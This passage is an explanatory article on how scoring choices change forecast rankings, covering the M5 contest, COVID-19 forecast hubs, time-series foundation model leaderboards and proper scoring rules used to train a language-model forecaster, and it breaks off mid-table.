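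The totals were so erratic because correlated errors accumulate when forecasts are added up. The variance of a sum of errors is the sum of their variances plus twice the sum of the covariances between each pair. Independent errors would largely cancel out, but if every pair among 30,490 errors of equal variance had a correlation of just 0.001, the variance of the total would be about 31 times what it would be under independence. Store-wide surprises such as extreme weather can produce such correlations, and the models' training ignored these correlations. Ma and Fildes called the final rankings "somewhat of a lottery" and recommended that future contests use several test periods.

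Hewamalage and colleagues concluded more narrowly that small differences in M5 rank were unreliable, but they expected broad findings, such as the success of decision-tree methods, to hold. Ma and Fildes's product-store results support this.

### A stable ranking that rewards forecasts of zero

On the full data, the official ranking of the top 50 correlated at 0.49 with the ranking by symmetric percentage error, 0.54 with the ranking by weighted percentage error and 0.50 with the ranking by sales-weighted absolute error. The percentage errors were also more stable, so they might look like better measures.

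Another experiment by Hewamalage and colleagues shows why that does not follow. Some M5 teams had multiplied their forecasts by a constant, which contestants called a "magic number", to correct for expected growth or decline. The researchers looked for the multiplier between 0 and 2 that most improved each team's score. For symmetric percentage error at the product-store level, the best multiplier for every team was zero.

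Suppose a product sells one unit on three days out of ten. A forecast of 0.3 units a day matches average sales. Its symmetric error is 200%, the maximum, on the seven days without sales and 108% on the other three, for an average of 172%. A forecast of zero would lead a shop to stop stocking the product, yet its error averages 60%, because it is 200% off on the three days with sales and exactly right on the other seven.

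At the product-store level, symmetric percentage error had a rank stability of 1.00 across random halves of the data. A stable ranking doesn't necessarily reflect forecast quality, since, as the researchers point out, ranking the teams alphabetically would be perfectly stable too.

The experiment also exposed a weakness in the official measure for total sales, where much of a team's rank depended on whether its forecasts were slightly too high or too low overall. When the researchers gave every team its best multiplier, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the old one at the product-store level but only 0.62 for total sales.

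### Scoring ranges of COVID-19 cases

Teams in the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub predicted weekly cases and deaths in 32 countries, one to four weeks ahead. They submitted 23 quantiles for each forecast. The 75% quantile, for example, is the number that the forecaster thinks cases have a 75% chance of staying below.

The hub scored these forecasts with the weighted interval score (WIS), a proper scoring rule described in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021). Lower scores are better. Let *q* be the forecast's quantile for probability *τ* and *y* the outcome. If *q* is below *y*, the penalty is 2*τ*(*y* − *q*); otherwise it is 2(1 − *τ*)(*q* − *y*). The WIS is the average penalty over all the quantiles.

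Suppose a forecast has a 25% quantile of 80 cases, a median of 100 and a 75% quantile of 130, and 150 cases occur. The penalties are 0.5 × 70 = 35, 1 × 50 = 50 and 1.5 × 20 = 30, so the WIS, which is their mean, is 38.3. If 100 cases had occurred, the WIS would still have been 8.3 because the forecast was uncertain. For a forecast with only a median, the WIS is the absolute error.

Like absolute error, the WIS grows with the size of the numbers being forecast. If every figure in the example were 1,000 times larger, the score would be about 38,300 instead of 38.3, though the forecast would be no worse in relative terms. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) proposed taking the natural logarithm of the forecasts and the outcome before scoring them. They first added 1 to every number, because zero has no logarithm. On this scale, both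 versions of the example score 0.31.

The weighting of large and small series can change which model ranks first. Suppose a large country has 100,000 cases and a small one has 1,000, and two models each forecast a single number for each country.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast, large country | 110,000 | 130,000 |
| Forecast, small country | 500 | 900 |
| **Average error in cases** | **5,250** | **15,050** |
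| Log error, large country | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Log error, small country | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| **Average log error** | **0.39** | **0.18** |

Model A scores better on case counts because it was more accurate in the large country. Scoring the logarithms of the counts instead puts Model B ahead, because its worst forecast was 30% too high, while Model A predicted only half the cases in the small country.

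A score remains proper if the analyst transforms the forecasts and outcomes before scoring them, but not if the analyst calculates the WIS first and then takes its logarithm. Bosse and colleagues show in a simulation that the second procedure rewards forecasts with too little uncertainty. The log score described earlier avoids the problem of scale, because transforming the data does not change the differences between forecasters' scores. But it needs a full probability distribution, and the hub had collected only quantiles.

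### Which models moved

Bosse and colleagues compared the two scales using seven models with enough forecasts between March 2021 and December 2022. For each pair of models, they divided one model's average WIS by the other's, using only the forecasts both had made. They then calculated each model's relative skill, which is the geometric mean of its ratios. Lower is better.

The hub's ensemble, which combined the submitted forecasts, came first on both scales. For cases two weeks ahead, the biggest changes on the log scale were to a model called ILM-EKF, which did better, and the hub's baseline, which did worse. ILM-EKF had often predicted too many cases, and the log scale penalizes large overshoots less. The baseline projected the latest count forward with a wide range that often included zero. In a country that has had tens of thousands of cases, the difference between zero and a few hundred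 is small in raw counts but very large in logarithms.

For any single forecast, the two scales mostly ranked the models in the same order. The rankings diverged when Bosse and colleagues averaged over countries and weeks, so the main cause was the weight each forecast received. They estimated that for cases two weeks ahead, the ensemble's WIS was proportional to its median forecast raised to the power 0.88. By that formula, the score for a forecast of 100,000 cases would be about 3,200 times the score for a forecast of 10. On the log scale, the smaller forecast would have the worse score, by a factor of about two.

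Timing mattered as well as country size. Missing a wave's peak led to a very large penalty when forecasts were scored on raw counts, because counts are highest then. Missing the start of a new wave added little to the raw-count penalty but a lot to the penalty on the log scale. In Germany, for example, the ensemble's forecasts before the rise of July 2021 scored much worse on the log scale.

Using the log scale requires choosing how much to add before taking logarithms. Adding 0.001 instead of 1 gave the smallest countries the most weight, while adding a very large number restored the weights countries had under raw counts. Bosse and colleagues also removed about 13% of the observations as anomalies, along with a few very inaccurate forecasts (under 0.2% of any model's total) that would have distorted the averages. They did this to show the effect of the log scale clearly, and noted that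 an ordinary evaluation should usually keep such forecasts.

### Hospital beds and growth rates

The argument for scoring raw counts is that every extra patient needs care. An error of 10,000 cases strains hospitals more than an error of 100, even if the smaller error is larger in percentage terms. Bracher and colleagues therefore thought it desirable to give more weight to places and times with many infections.

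The argument for using logarithms is that epidemics tend to grow by multiplication. Suppose there are 1,000 cases this week and the number doubles weekly, reaching 4,000 in two weeks. One forecaster expects cases to multiply by 1.5 each week and predicts 2,250. Another expects them to multiply by 2.67 and predicts 7,111. Both are wrong about weekly growth by the same factor, so their absolute log errors are both 0.58, but the first misses by 1,750 cases and the second by 3,111. An epidemiologist who wants to know which model best describes how the disease spreads would prefer the log scale, and so might an official who needs early warning while numbers are low.

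The hospital argument can also support a score other than the WIS. In *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023) used forecasts to divide a fixed supply of a medical resource among regions, then counted the unmet need that a better division would have avoided. Suppose a forecast implies that a second region will need four times as much as the first, so the first gets 2 of ten units and the second gets 8. If they actually need 1 and 10, two units of need go unmet. Perfect foresight would have left one unmet, so the score is the difference, 1.

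A forecast that doubled the expected need in both regions would produce the same split and the same score, but a different WIS. Gerding and colleagues applied their method to forecasts of US COVID-19 admissions around the Omicron wave and found that its ranking could differ substantially from the ranking by WIS. Raw counts suit a planner deciding how many beds to open, but someone dividing a fixed number of beds needs the right proportions between regions.

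### Practice since 2023

*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts of weekly hospital admissions on both scales. FluSight is the influenza forecasting project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In each season, the top five models were the same on both scales. Their order was also the same in 2021–22, but in 2022–23 two of them overtook the model that was second on raw counts.

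JHU_IDD-CovidSP, a model further down the ranking, moved much more. On raw counts it came last of 18 in 2022–23, with a relative WIS of 1.88, where 1 is the baseline's score. On the log scale its relative WIS was 0.82, better than the baseline and sixth overall. Relative WIS divides by the baseline's score only after averaging, so the weeks and states with the most admissions still have the most influence on the raw-count score.

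Raw counts remain the usual choice. *EpiFlow* (2026), which tests forecasts based on wastewater, calls the WIS the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* ranks models by total WIS, which puts the FluSight ensemble 8th of 32 in 2023–24 and 20th of 42 in 2024–25. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* (Becker, Sherratt and colleagues, 2026) returns to the European hub's data and also scores raw counts, but analyses five countries separately. This stops a large country from outweighing a small one, although weeks with many cases still count for more within each country.

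## Relative errors on leaderboards of pretrained time-series models

Teams in the M5 fitted their models to Walmart's past sales before forecasting future sales. Developers of a pretrained time-series model instead train one neural network on many series from many fields. Users then give it the past values of a new series and get a forecast without refitting the model. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, note that running such a model on benchmark data is the only way to judge it, and that people use the scores to choose which model to deploy.

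The two dominant leaderboards are *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) and *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025). GIFT-Eval, from Salesforce, has 97 tasks built from 23 datasets. It had 133 complete submissions in September 2026, according to *OpenTSLM TeeMoE* (2026). fev-bench has 100 tasks from 96 datasets, and 46 of the tasks supply extra information such as planned promotions. Its leaderboard had 29 methods in September 2026, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026).

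### From forecast errors to a leaderboard score

Both benchmarks score the central forecast with MASE, dividing its error by the average change from one seasonal cycle to the next. For a monthly series, that is the average difference between each month and the same month a year earlier. Both score the whole distribution by applying the quantile penalty used in the WIS to nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%. GIFT-Eval calls its version the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), although it is an approximation of that score.

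The next step is to divide each score by that of the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the last season. If a model has a MASE of 0.9 on a task where the seasonal naive forecast has 1.2, its relative error is 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75. If its relative error on a second task is 0.48, the geometric mean of the two is √(0.75 × 0.48) = 0.60. GIFT-Eval reports this mean, while fev-bench subtracts it from 1 and reports a skill score of 40%.

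Both leaderboards also rank models by how often they beat others. GIFT-Eval ranks all entrants on each task and averages the ranks. fev-bench reports a win rate, the share of task-opponent pairs in which a model had the lower error, with ties counting half. Shchur and colleagues prove that average rank and win rate always put models in the same order, because with *M* entrants the win rate equals 1 − (average rank − 1) ÷ (*M* − 1).

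The 2024 GIFT-Eval paper used MAPE to score central forecasts and average rank on CRPS to set the final order. The organisers later switched to MASE and the geometric mean, according to the file history of the *GIFT-Eval* page on Hugging Face. In the original results, MAPE, average CRPS and average rank each put a different model first in three of the seven fields. In economics and finance, for example, Chronos-Large came first on MAPE, TimesFM on average CRPS and Moirai-Large on average rank. The last two measures differed only in how they combined the same CRPS values.

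The two quantile scores also weight series differently. GIFT-Eval's CRPS divides the sum of the errors in a dataset by the sum of the actual values, so series with large values count for more, as they did in the COVID-19 hub. Its MASE scales each series separately. A model that ranks higher on MASE than on CRPS may therefore be better at central forecasts, or only better on series with small values. Shchur and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in fev-bench by using the MASE divisor for both scores.

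### What the geometric mean protects

Suppose method X has errors of 1 and 10 on two tasks, and method Y has errors of 2 and 5.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y's error ÷ X's error | 2 | 0.5 | **1.25** | **1** |
| X's error ÷ Y's error | 0.5 | 2 | **1.25** | **1** |

Suppose one method has twice the error of another on one dataset and half its error on a second. The arithmetic mean of the relative errors is 1.25 whichever method is the baseline, so each appears 25% worse than the other. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases, because the doubling and halving cancel out.

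The baseline still affects how impressive a result looks. TimesFM-3, a Google model released in August 2026, has a relative CRPS of 0.4557 on GIFT-Eval, and Amazon's Chronos-2 has 0.4854. TimesFM-3's error is 54% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's, but only 6% lower than Chronos-2's (0.4557 ÷ 0.4854 = 0.94). The forecasting researcher Rob Hyndman warns in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* that papers on pretrained models often compare them with badly tuned statistical methods and then claim that the pretrained models are better.

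In July 2025 GIFT-Eval's organisers corrected the scores of the naive and seasonal naive forecasts, which changed the divisor for every entry. Most places stayed the same, according to the update log in Salesforce AI Research's *GIFT-EVAL*. AutoETS and Timer each fell two places, to 35th and 36th, and N-BEATS rose one, to 27th. Changing the divisor does not affect the order under geometric means or average ranks, so these moves probably happened because the two baselines are also ranked on the leaderboard.

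In the fev-bench version, the choice of baseline can affect the ranking only because fev-bench raises error ratios below 0.01 to 0.01 and lowers those above 100 to 100. Suppose X has errors of 1 and 6 on two tasks, and Y has errors of 2 and 4. X has the lower geometric mean. But if the baseline's errors are 1,000 and 10, both methods' first ratios become 0.01, and Y ranks higher because its second ratio is 0.4 and X's is 0.6. Ratios below 0.01 or above 100 should be rare on tasks where good models roughly halve the baseline's error.

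The type of average doesn't always matter. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) calculated the relative WIS of US forecasting models with both means and found no substantive difference. The two means are close whenever the ratios being averaged are similar.

### Average rank and the other entrants

Average ranks and win rates need no baseline, but they depend on which other models are on the leaderboard. If model A beats model B on three of five tasks, A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6. Now a third model is added that comes last on those three tasks and between B and A on the other two. A's average worsens to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B takes the lead even though neither model's forecasts changed.

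New entrants to fev-bench have changed the older models' win rates, but the nine pretrained models in Shchur and colleagues' original results were still in the same order by win rate in September 2026. Chronos-2 had a win rate of 91.4% in the original results and 81.2% in September 2026, after stronger models had joined. Its skill score was 47.3% both times.

GIFT-Eval's overall leader depends on the averaging rule. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) reports that in November 2026 STRIDE w/ Synapse came first by average rank and EXAONE-Forecast-Agent came first by geometric mean. One entry was 43rd by average rank on MASE and 7th by geometric mean, and two others differed by 21 and 15 places between the two rankings. A model can produce such a gap by winning a few tasks by wide margins, because average rank ignores the size of the margin.

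The change of leader may be chance. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* also tested which entries were statistically distinguishable from the leader. Under average rank, two entries were indistinguishable from it, including EXAONE-Forecast-Agent. Under the geometric mean, 16 were, including STRIDE w/ Synapse. So neither rule shows that EXAONE-Forecast-Agent or STRIDE w/ Synapse is better than the other. Average rank distinguishes many more entries from the leader, probably because a few extreme ratios add noise to a geometric mean but have a limited effect on ranks.

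### One leader on three benchmarks

Many of the top GIFT-Eval entries are agents or ensembles that choose among or combine pretrained models. *t0* (2026), the technical report on two new models, leaves these out and compares single pretrained models that forecast without further training. It adds a third benchmark, TIME, which scores models as GIFT-Eval does but on 50 new datasets. The table gives the ranks of five models among the 18 compared on GIFT-Eval, 21 on fev-bench and 13 on TIME.

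| Model | GIFT-Eval, CRPS | GIFT-Eval, MASE | fev-bench, skill score | fev-bench, win rate | TIME, CRPS | TIME, MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| t0-beta | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Toto-2.0-2.5B | 4 | 5 | 5= | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Chronos-2 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| TiRex | 10 | 11 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 9 |

TimesFM-3 leads on every score. Its developers' announcement, *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026), also puts it first among pretrained models by average rank on all three benchmarks, for both central and distributional forecasts. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) divided the benchmarks by eight structural features of the series. TimesFM-3 came first on at least five of the eight in every set of tasks, under both of the paper's error measures. This is good evidence that its lead did not depend on the scoring formula.

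It may not have kept the lead for long. *Timestral* (2026), published in October, reports that its own largest model came first on all six scores it compared, two from each benchmark, so the choice of score again did not change which model won.

Below first place, the choice of benchmark changed models' ranks more than the choice of measure did. On GIFT-Eval, rankings by CRPS and MASE have a rank correlation of 0.97. But Chronos-2 ranks 9th by CRPS on GIFT-Eval and 2nd on fev-bench, probably partly because GIFT-Eval provides little of the extra information that Chronos-2 can use. On the 42 fev-bench tasks where such information varies over time, Shchur and colleagues found that using it raised Chronos-2's skill score from 40.9% to 47.0%.

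Many of the lower-ranked models are nearly tied. The model t0-alpha ranks 12th on GIFT-Eval by CRPS, yet it beat fifth-placed TiRex-2 on 45% of the tasks (confidence interval 35% to 56%). Its rank also depends on the mix of tasks. Among the 17 models compared before t0-beta was added, t0-alpha ranked 12th on short forecasts, which make up 55 of the 97 tasks, and 6th on long ones. By contrast, the top three models in the original fev-bench results kept the same order when Shchur and colleagues gave each field, or each data frequency, equal total weight.

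*Position* (2026) compared ten benchmarks from several areas of AI and found that the rankings of time-series models were the most fragile, partly because a single unusual dataset can dominate an average.

### Central forecasts and ranges

In April 2026 IBM Research's *IBM's newest time-series models cover a full range of enterprise prediction tasks* reported that FlowState-r1.1 led GIFT-Eval on MASE, which scores point forecasts, and PatchTST-FM-r1 led on CRPS, which scores probabilistic forecasts. The MASE claim covered only models that had not trained on any GIFT-Eval data, while the CRPS claim did not have that restriction. That difference could explain some or all of the change in leader.

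The original fev-bench results give cleaner examples, because the entrants and the scaling stay the same. By win rate, the top eight models were in the same order on MASE, which scores central forecasts, and on the quantile score, which scores distributional ones. Lower down, CatBoost ranked above TFT on MASE (52.4% to 45.7%) but below it on the quantile score (34.4% to 51.4%). By skill score, second place went to TiRex on the quantile score (42.6% to 42.2%) and to TimesFM-2.5 on MASE (30.2% to 30.0%). Shchur and colleagues' bootstrap on the quantile score showed no clear winner between those two.

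AutoETS, an automatic version of exponential smoothing, does much worse when a leaderboard scores its forecast ranges as well as its central forecasts. Its skill score on fev-bench was 2.3% for central forecasts and −26.8% for quantiles, which means its quantile error averaged 27% higher than the baseline's. Yet its win rate on quantiles was 33.0%, well above the baseline's 19.6%. It often beat the baseline but sometimes did far worse. On Hugging Face's *BOOM leaderboard*, which ranks models on data from computer systems, it had a relative MASE of 0.842 and a relative CRPS of 1.975.

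Neither benchmark tests the extremes of a forecast, because both score only quantiles from 10% to 90%. When a user requests a 1% quantile from t0-alpha, the released software returns the 10% quantile. On GIFT-Eval data, 10.9% of outcomes fell below the returned value, when only about 1% should have. This error would badly mislead a company planning for rare shortages, but fixing it would not change the model's leaderboard score.

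Like MAE, MASE is a poor measure of forecast quality on data with many zeros. Yang and colleagues scored four versions of Chronos, with 20 million to 709 million parameters, on daily rainfall data in which about 73% of days were dry. The models' median forecasts were usually zero, so the smallest model had the same MASE as each larger one on at least 97% of the test periods. The 46-million-parameter version scored 0.6398, the same as always forecasting no rain.

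### Leaked test data

Developers of pretrained models collect training data from the same public archives that supply the benchmarks, so a model may have trained on the series it must forecast. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a comparison in which three models had trained on three of the test datasets. It reports that their squared errors were 47% to 184% lower than those of the best other models. An error cannot be more than 100% lower than another, so the best other models' errors were presumably 47% to 184% higher.

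Both leaderboards rely on developers to report overlaps between a model's training data and the benchmark. GIFT-Eval flags the affected models and lets viewers filter them out. On fev-bench, the organisers replace a model's score on each affected task with that of an older model, Chronos-Bolt, which changes some rankings. For example, t0-alpha, which reported eight such tasks, has a skill score of 42.2%, below TiRex's 42.6%, but would have scored 42.9% with its own forecasts.

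Shchur and colleagues also excluded Moirai-2.0, because it had too many overlaps, and then removed the ten tasks reported as leaked for any other model. The order of the remaining models did not change. Chronos-2 still led, with a skill score of 47.0% instead of 47.3%, while TiRex's lead over TimesFM-2.5 shrank from 0.4 points to 0.1. Both versions of the ranking exclude the leaked scores, so the test shows that the order does not depend on how the organisers handle known leaks. It cannot detect unreported leaks.

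Yang and colleagues measured the effect of one confirmed leak. They compared Chronos's forecasts for US rain gauges in its training data with its forecasts for other gauges from the same network and years. The model did slightly worse on the gauges it had trained on. After adjusting for how hard each series was to forecast, they concluded that any advantage from the leak was at most 5.2% of the model's training loss, or 5.7% when they allowed for nearby gauges recording the same storms. Even the higher limit is small, but so are the gaps between leading models. On GIFT-Eval, t0-beta is 4.0% behind TimesFM-3 on CRPS and 0.45% ahead of Toto-2.0-2.5B. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the leak's effect is measured in training loss and the gaps are measured in CRPS.

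Near-duplicates of test series are harder to find than exact copies. Yang and colleagues added both to the training data of several models. TimesFM was the only model family that clearly benefited from near-duplicates as well as from blends of a test series with other series. They tested TimesFM 1.0 and 2.0, but not the current version.

Testing on new data is a more direct check for leaks. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) ranks models each week on live data. Over four weekly rankings, first place shifted among Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS, although Chronos-2 had clearly led the other three on fev-bench. Each week is a small sample, so these shifts don't necessarily mean that leaks had helped Chronos-2 on fev-bench.

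*It's TIME* (2026) introduces the TIME benchmark, which uses new datasets partly to avoid contamination. For the 13 models that *t0* lists on both TIME and GIFT-Eval, the two CRPS rankings have a rank correlation of 0.91 and the same leader. This is reassuring for models that existed when TIME appeared in February 2026, but less so for TimesFM-3, which came out six months later, when the TIME datasets were public too.

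## One language model trained under five proper scoring rules

The Brier and log scores both reward honest probabilities, but a different forecaster came first under each in the opening example of 20 events. Proper scoring rules can rank forecasters differently because they give different weights to the decisions that people might base on a forecast. In 2026, researchers tested whether the choice of rule also matters in training an AI forecaster.

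### From decisions to scores

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, uses the choice of whether to carry an umbrella to explain the connection. Suppose leaving it at home on a rainy day means a loss of 3, and carrying it on a dry day means a loss of 2. Carrying it is worthwhile if the chance of rain is above 2 ÷ (2 + 3) = 40%.

Any choice between acting and not acting has a threshold *q* of this kind. If the costs of the two mistakes are scaled to add up to 1, acting unnecessarily costs *q* and failing to act costs 1 − *q*. Forecasts of 45% and 70% lead to the same decision about the umbrella, so that decision alone cannot show which forecast is better. A more sensitive score adds up the losses over all thresholds, giving each a weight *w*(*q*). For a forecast *f*, the penalties are

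event happens: ∫ (1 − *q*) *w*(*q*) d*q*, from *f* to 1

event does not happen: ∫ *q* *w*(*q*) d*q*, from 0 to *f*.

The first integral starts at *f* because someone who trusts the forecast does not act when the threshold is *f* or higher. M. J. Schervish showed in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) that, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule for yes/no events has this form. Such a rule is strictly proper if every range of thresholds has positive weight.

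A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score, because the integral of 2(1 − *q*) from *f* to 1 is (1 − *f*)². The log score has the weight 1/[*q*(1 − *q*)], and its penalty when the event happens takes one line to derive:

∫ (1 − *q*) ÷ [*q*(1 − *q*)] d*q* = ∫ d*q*/*q* = −ln *f*, from *f* to 1.

The Brier score therefore suits someone who is equally likely to face any threshold, with the same amount at stake each time. The log score suits someone whose decisions depend on probabilities near 0 or 1. Levinstein's example is house insurance, where a 1% chance of fire calls for a very different policy from a 0.01% chance. The log score is an imperfect fit even there, because it also distinguishes between chances of one in a million and one in ten million, which no homeowner would treat differently.

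Two other kinds of proper rule matter for the training experiment. The spherical score divides the probability given to the outcome that occurred by √[*f*² + (1 − *f*)²], so higher is better and the maximum is 1. It gives the most weight to thresholds near 50%. The beta family lets the analyst choose the weighting by setting α and β in *w*(*q*) ∝ *q*^(α − 1) × (1 − *q*)^(β − 1). Setting both to 1 gives the Brier score, up to a constant multiple, and setting both to 0 gives the log score. Beta(2,8) gives the most weight to a threshold of 12.5%, and Beta(8,8) puts 90% of its weight between 30% and 70%.

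The table shows the weight each rule gives to four thresholds, relative to its weight at 50%.

| Rule | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log | 25 | 2.8 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Spherical | 0.36 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Beta(2,8) | 2.4 | 12 | 1 | 0.00002 |
| Beta(8,8) | under 0.00001 | 0.0008 | 1 | 0.0008 |

### Where two loss curves cross

*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) recommends plotting each forecaster's average loss at every threshold. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, every proper rule ranks the first forecaster at least as high. If the curves cross, their ranking can depend on the rule.

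In the example of 20 events, of which 19 happened, the curves cross at 95%. Below a threshold of 80%, both forecasts lead to the same decisions. Between 80% and 95%, the forecaster who always says 99.9% does better, because the benefit of acting on the 19 events that happen outweighs the harm of one false alarm. Between 95% and 99.9%, a false alarm does more harm, and the 80% forecaster does better. On the Brier score, the 99.9% forecaster gains 0.0225 in the lower of these two ranges and loses 0.0024 in the upper one. On the log score, the gain is 0.094 and the loss is 0.148, because that rule gives much more weight to thresholds close to 100%.

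Real forecasts sometimes produce a clear winner. Ehm and colleagues compared a survey of professional forecasters with a statistical model based on interest rates. Both gave probabilities that the US economy was shrinking in the current quarter, over 186 quarters. The survey had the lower loss at every threshold, so no proper rule could rank the model first. The professionals had the advantage of seeing news from within the quarter.

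With more forecasters, a ranking is less likely to hold under every proper scoring rule. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, ranked ten members of the public who had forecast the same 21 world events. The rankings by Brier score and log score had a rank correlation of only 0.15. One person, who made several extreme forecasts and got some of them wrong, came third on the Brier score and last on the log score. Ehm and colleagues drew the loss curves for artificial data that imitated these ten forecasters. One forecaster did at least as well as the other at every threshold in only three of the 45 pairs.

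Earlier researchers had concluded that the choice among proper rules hardly matters. Merkle and Steyvers attribute this to those researchers comparing only a few popular rules. In their larger test of 624 people, the crowd's average forecast beat 519 of them on the Brier score, and about as many on the log score and other rules that treat high and low probabilities alike. On a beta score that mostly penalises low forecasts for events that happen, the average beat only 333, just over half. The average forecast was good at predicting that nothing would change, which counts for little under this rule.

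That rule is extreme, since it gives almost the same score to any forecast between 70% and 100%. But the test supports Merkle and Steyvers's advice to decide first how heavily to penalize false alarms relative to misses, which α ÷ (α + β) represents in the beta family. When they fixed that ratio at a moderate value, the choice among rules that shared it usually had little effect on their rankings.

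### When proper rules must agree

*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2019) shows that the choice of proper scoring rule cannot change the ranking of two forecasters if three conditions hold: one forecaster has all the other's information and more, both use correct models, and neither model contains errors from estimating its parameters on limited data. If any condition fails, the ranking may depend on the rule. Two language models with different training data would normally fail all three.

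Patton's results are about long-run averages, so chance can reverse a ranking even when the conditions hold. Chance can also make a crossing look more meaningful than it is. Ehm and colleagues compared professionals' inflation forecasts with those from a consumer survey. The professionals did better at low thresholds and the consumers at high ones, but the confidence band for the difference included zero at every threshold.

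Patton concludes that organisers should tell forecasters exactly which scoring rule they will use. Ehm and colleagues agree when forecasters are paid or ranked, but point out that a weather service has many users with different costs, and recommend showing the whole curve in such cases.

The threshold method works for yes/no events and for forecasts of the mean or a quantile of a quantity, such as inflation. Ehm and colleagues say it does not appear feasible to extend the method to probability forecasts for questions with three or more possible answers. Scoring rules can still disagree on such questions. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) gives a three-part example in which one forecast scores better under squared error and the other scores better under the log score.

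### Rare events and wrongly recorded outcomes

The weights also explain the example from Paleka and colleagues in which modest skill on coin-flip questions led to a better average Brier score than perfect foresight on events that happen 5% of the time. Paleka and colleagues add that no amount of skill on very rare events can make up for failing to tell 40% chances from 60% chances. Telling those apart improves the Brier score by 0.01 per question, about as much as perfect foresight on events with a 1% chance. It improves the log score by 0.020, but perfect foresight on the 1% events improves it by 0.056.

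This difference can reverse the ranking. Suppose the coin-flip specialist forecasts about 82% or 18% on each coin-flip question and is well calibrated, which gives the Brier score of 0.15 in the original example. In a set of 40 coin-flip questions and 60 rare-event questions, a different forecaster wins under each score.

| | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect on rare events, says 50% on coin flips | 0.100 | **−0.277** |
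| Says 5% on rare events, some skill on coin flips | **0.089** | −0.310 |

In the original set of 50 and 50, the coin-flip specialist wins on both scores, but only narrowly on the log score (−0.338 versus −0.347).

The log score's emphasis on extreme probabilities is a weakness when some outcomes are recorded wrongly. Paleka and colleagues analyse a case in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a fixed share of the recorded answers is wrong. If that share is 5%, an honest forecaster has an expected log score of −0.550. A forecaster with the same knowledge who never goes below 9% or above 91% gets −0.545 and ranks higher. This error rate is realistic, because an earlier study by some of the same researchers found that 1% to 5% of answers were wrong when an AI search tool determined the outcomes. Wrong records distort the Brier score too, but at this error rate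 an honest forecaster's expected score is at most 0.0025 per question worse than the best possible report's. Paleka and colleagues recommend publishing at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration together.

### Five rewards for the same model

Scoring rules can also shape the forecasts themselves when they are used to train a model. In August 2026, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues reported in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* that they had trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI language model, each with a different proper scoring rule as its reward. Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software produced the questions. The company presumably benefits from evidence that training improves forecasts, but it has less obvious reason to favour one rule over another. The other two authors are Ville Satopää of INSEAD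 and Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania.

The questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026. One was whether André Ventura would win Portugal's presidential runoff. The model received summaries of articles published before the forecast date and gave a probability. The researchers used 7,076 questions for training and kept 965 for the test, of which 28.5% resolved "yes".

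During training, the model made eight attempts at each question, writing out its reasoning and a forecast each time. The training software scored the forecasts and adjusted the model to make attempts with above-average scores more likely. All five rules are strictly proper, but they differ in how strongly they reward a given improvement. For an event that happens, raising the forecast from 1% to 10% improves the log reward by 2.30, about 14 times as much as raising it from 50% to 59%. The first change improves the Brier reward only about twice as much as the second.

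After training, each model answered every test question five times, and the researchers scored all the answers. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies across ten bins of forecasts.

| Reward used in training | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | **0.1648** | −0.5185 | 0.0568 |
| Log | 0.1653 | **−0.5132** | **0.0434** |
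| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.0449 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.0538 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.0954 |
| None (untrained) | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.1099 |

The Brier-trained and log-trained models each ranked first on the score they were trained on. But the Brier-trained model led the log-trained one by only 0.0005 on the Brier score, about a fortieth of its lead over the untrained model.

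The evidence that training helped is strong. In a bootstrap over the test questions, the 95% interval for improvement over the untrained model was 0.012 to 0.031 for the Brier-trained model and 0.012 to 0.030 for the log-trained model. The researchers did not publish an interval for the difference between the two trained models.

### Repeating the training

The match between the scoring rule and the reward that produced the best model looks much weaker in the paper's appendices. They report every model's scores under all five rules, using one answer per question, the median of the five answers, or all five answers separately. The table shows which reward produced the best model in each case.

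| Scored on | One answer | Median of five | All five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
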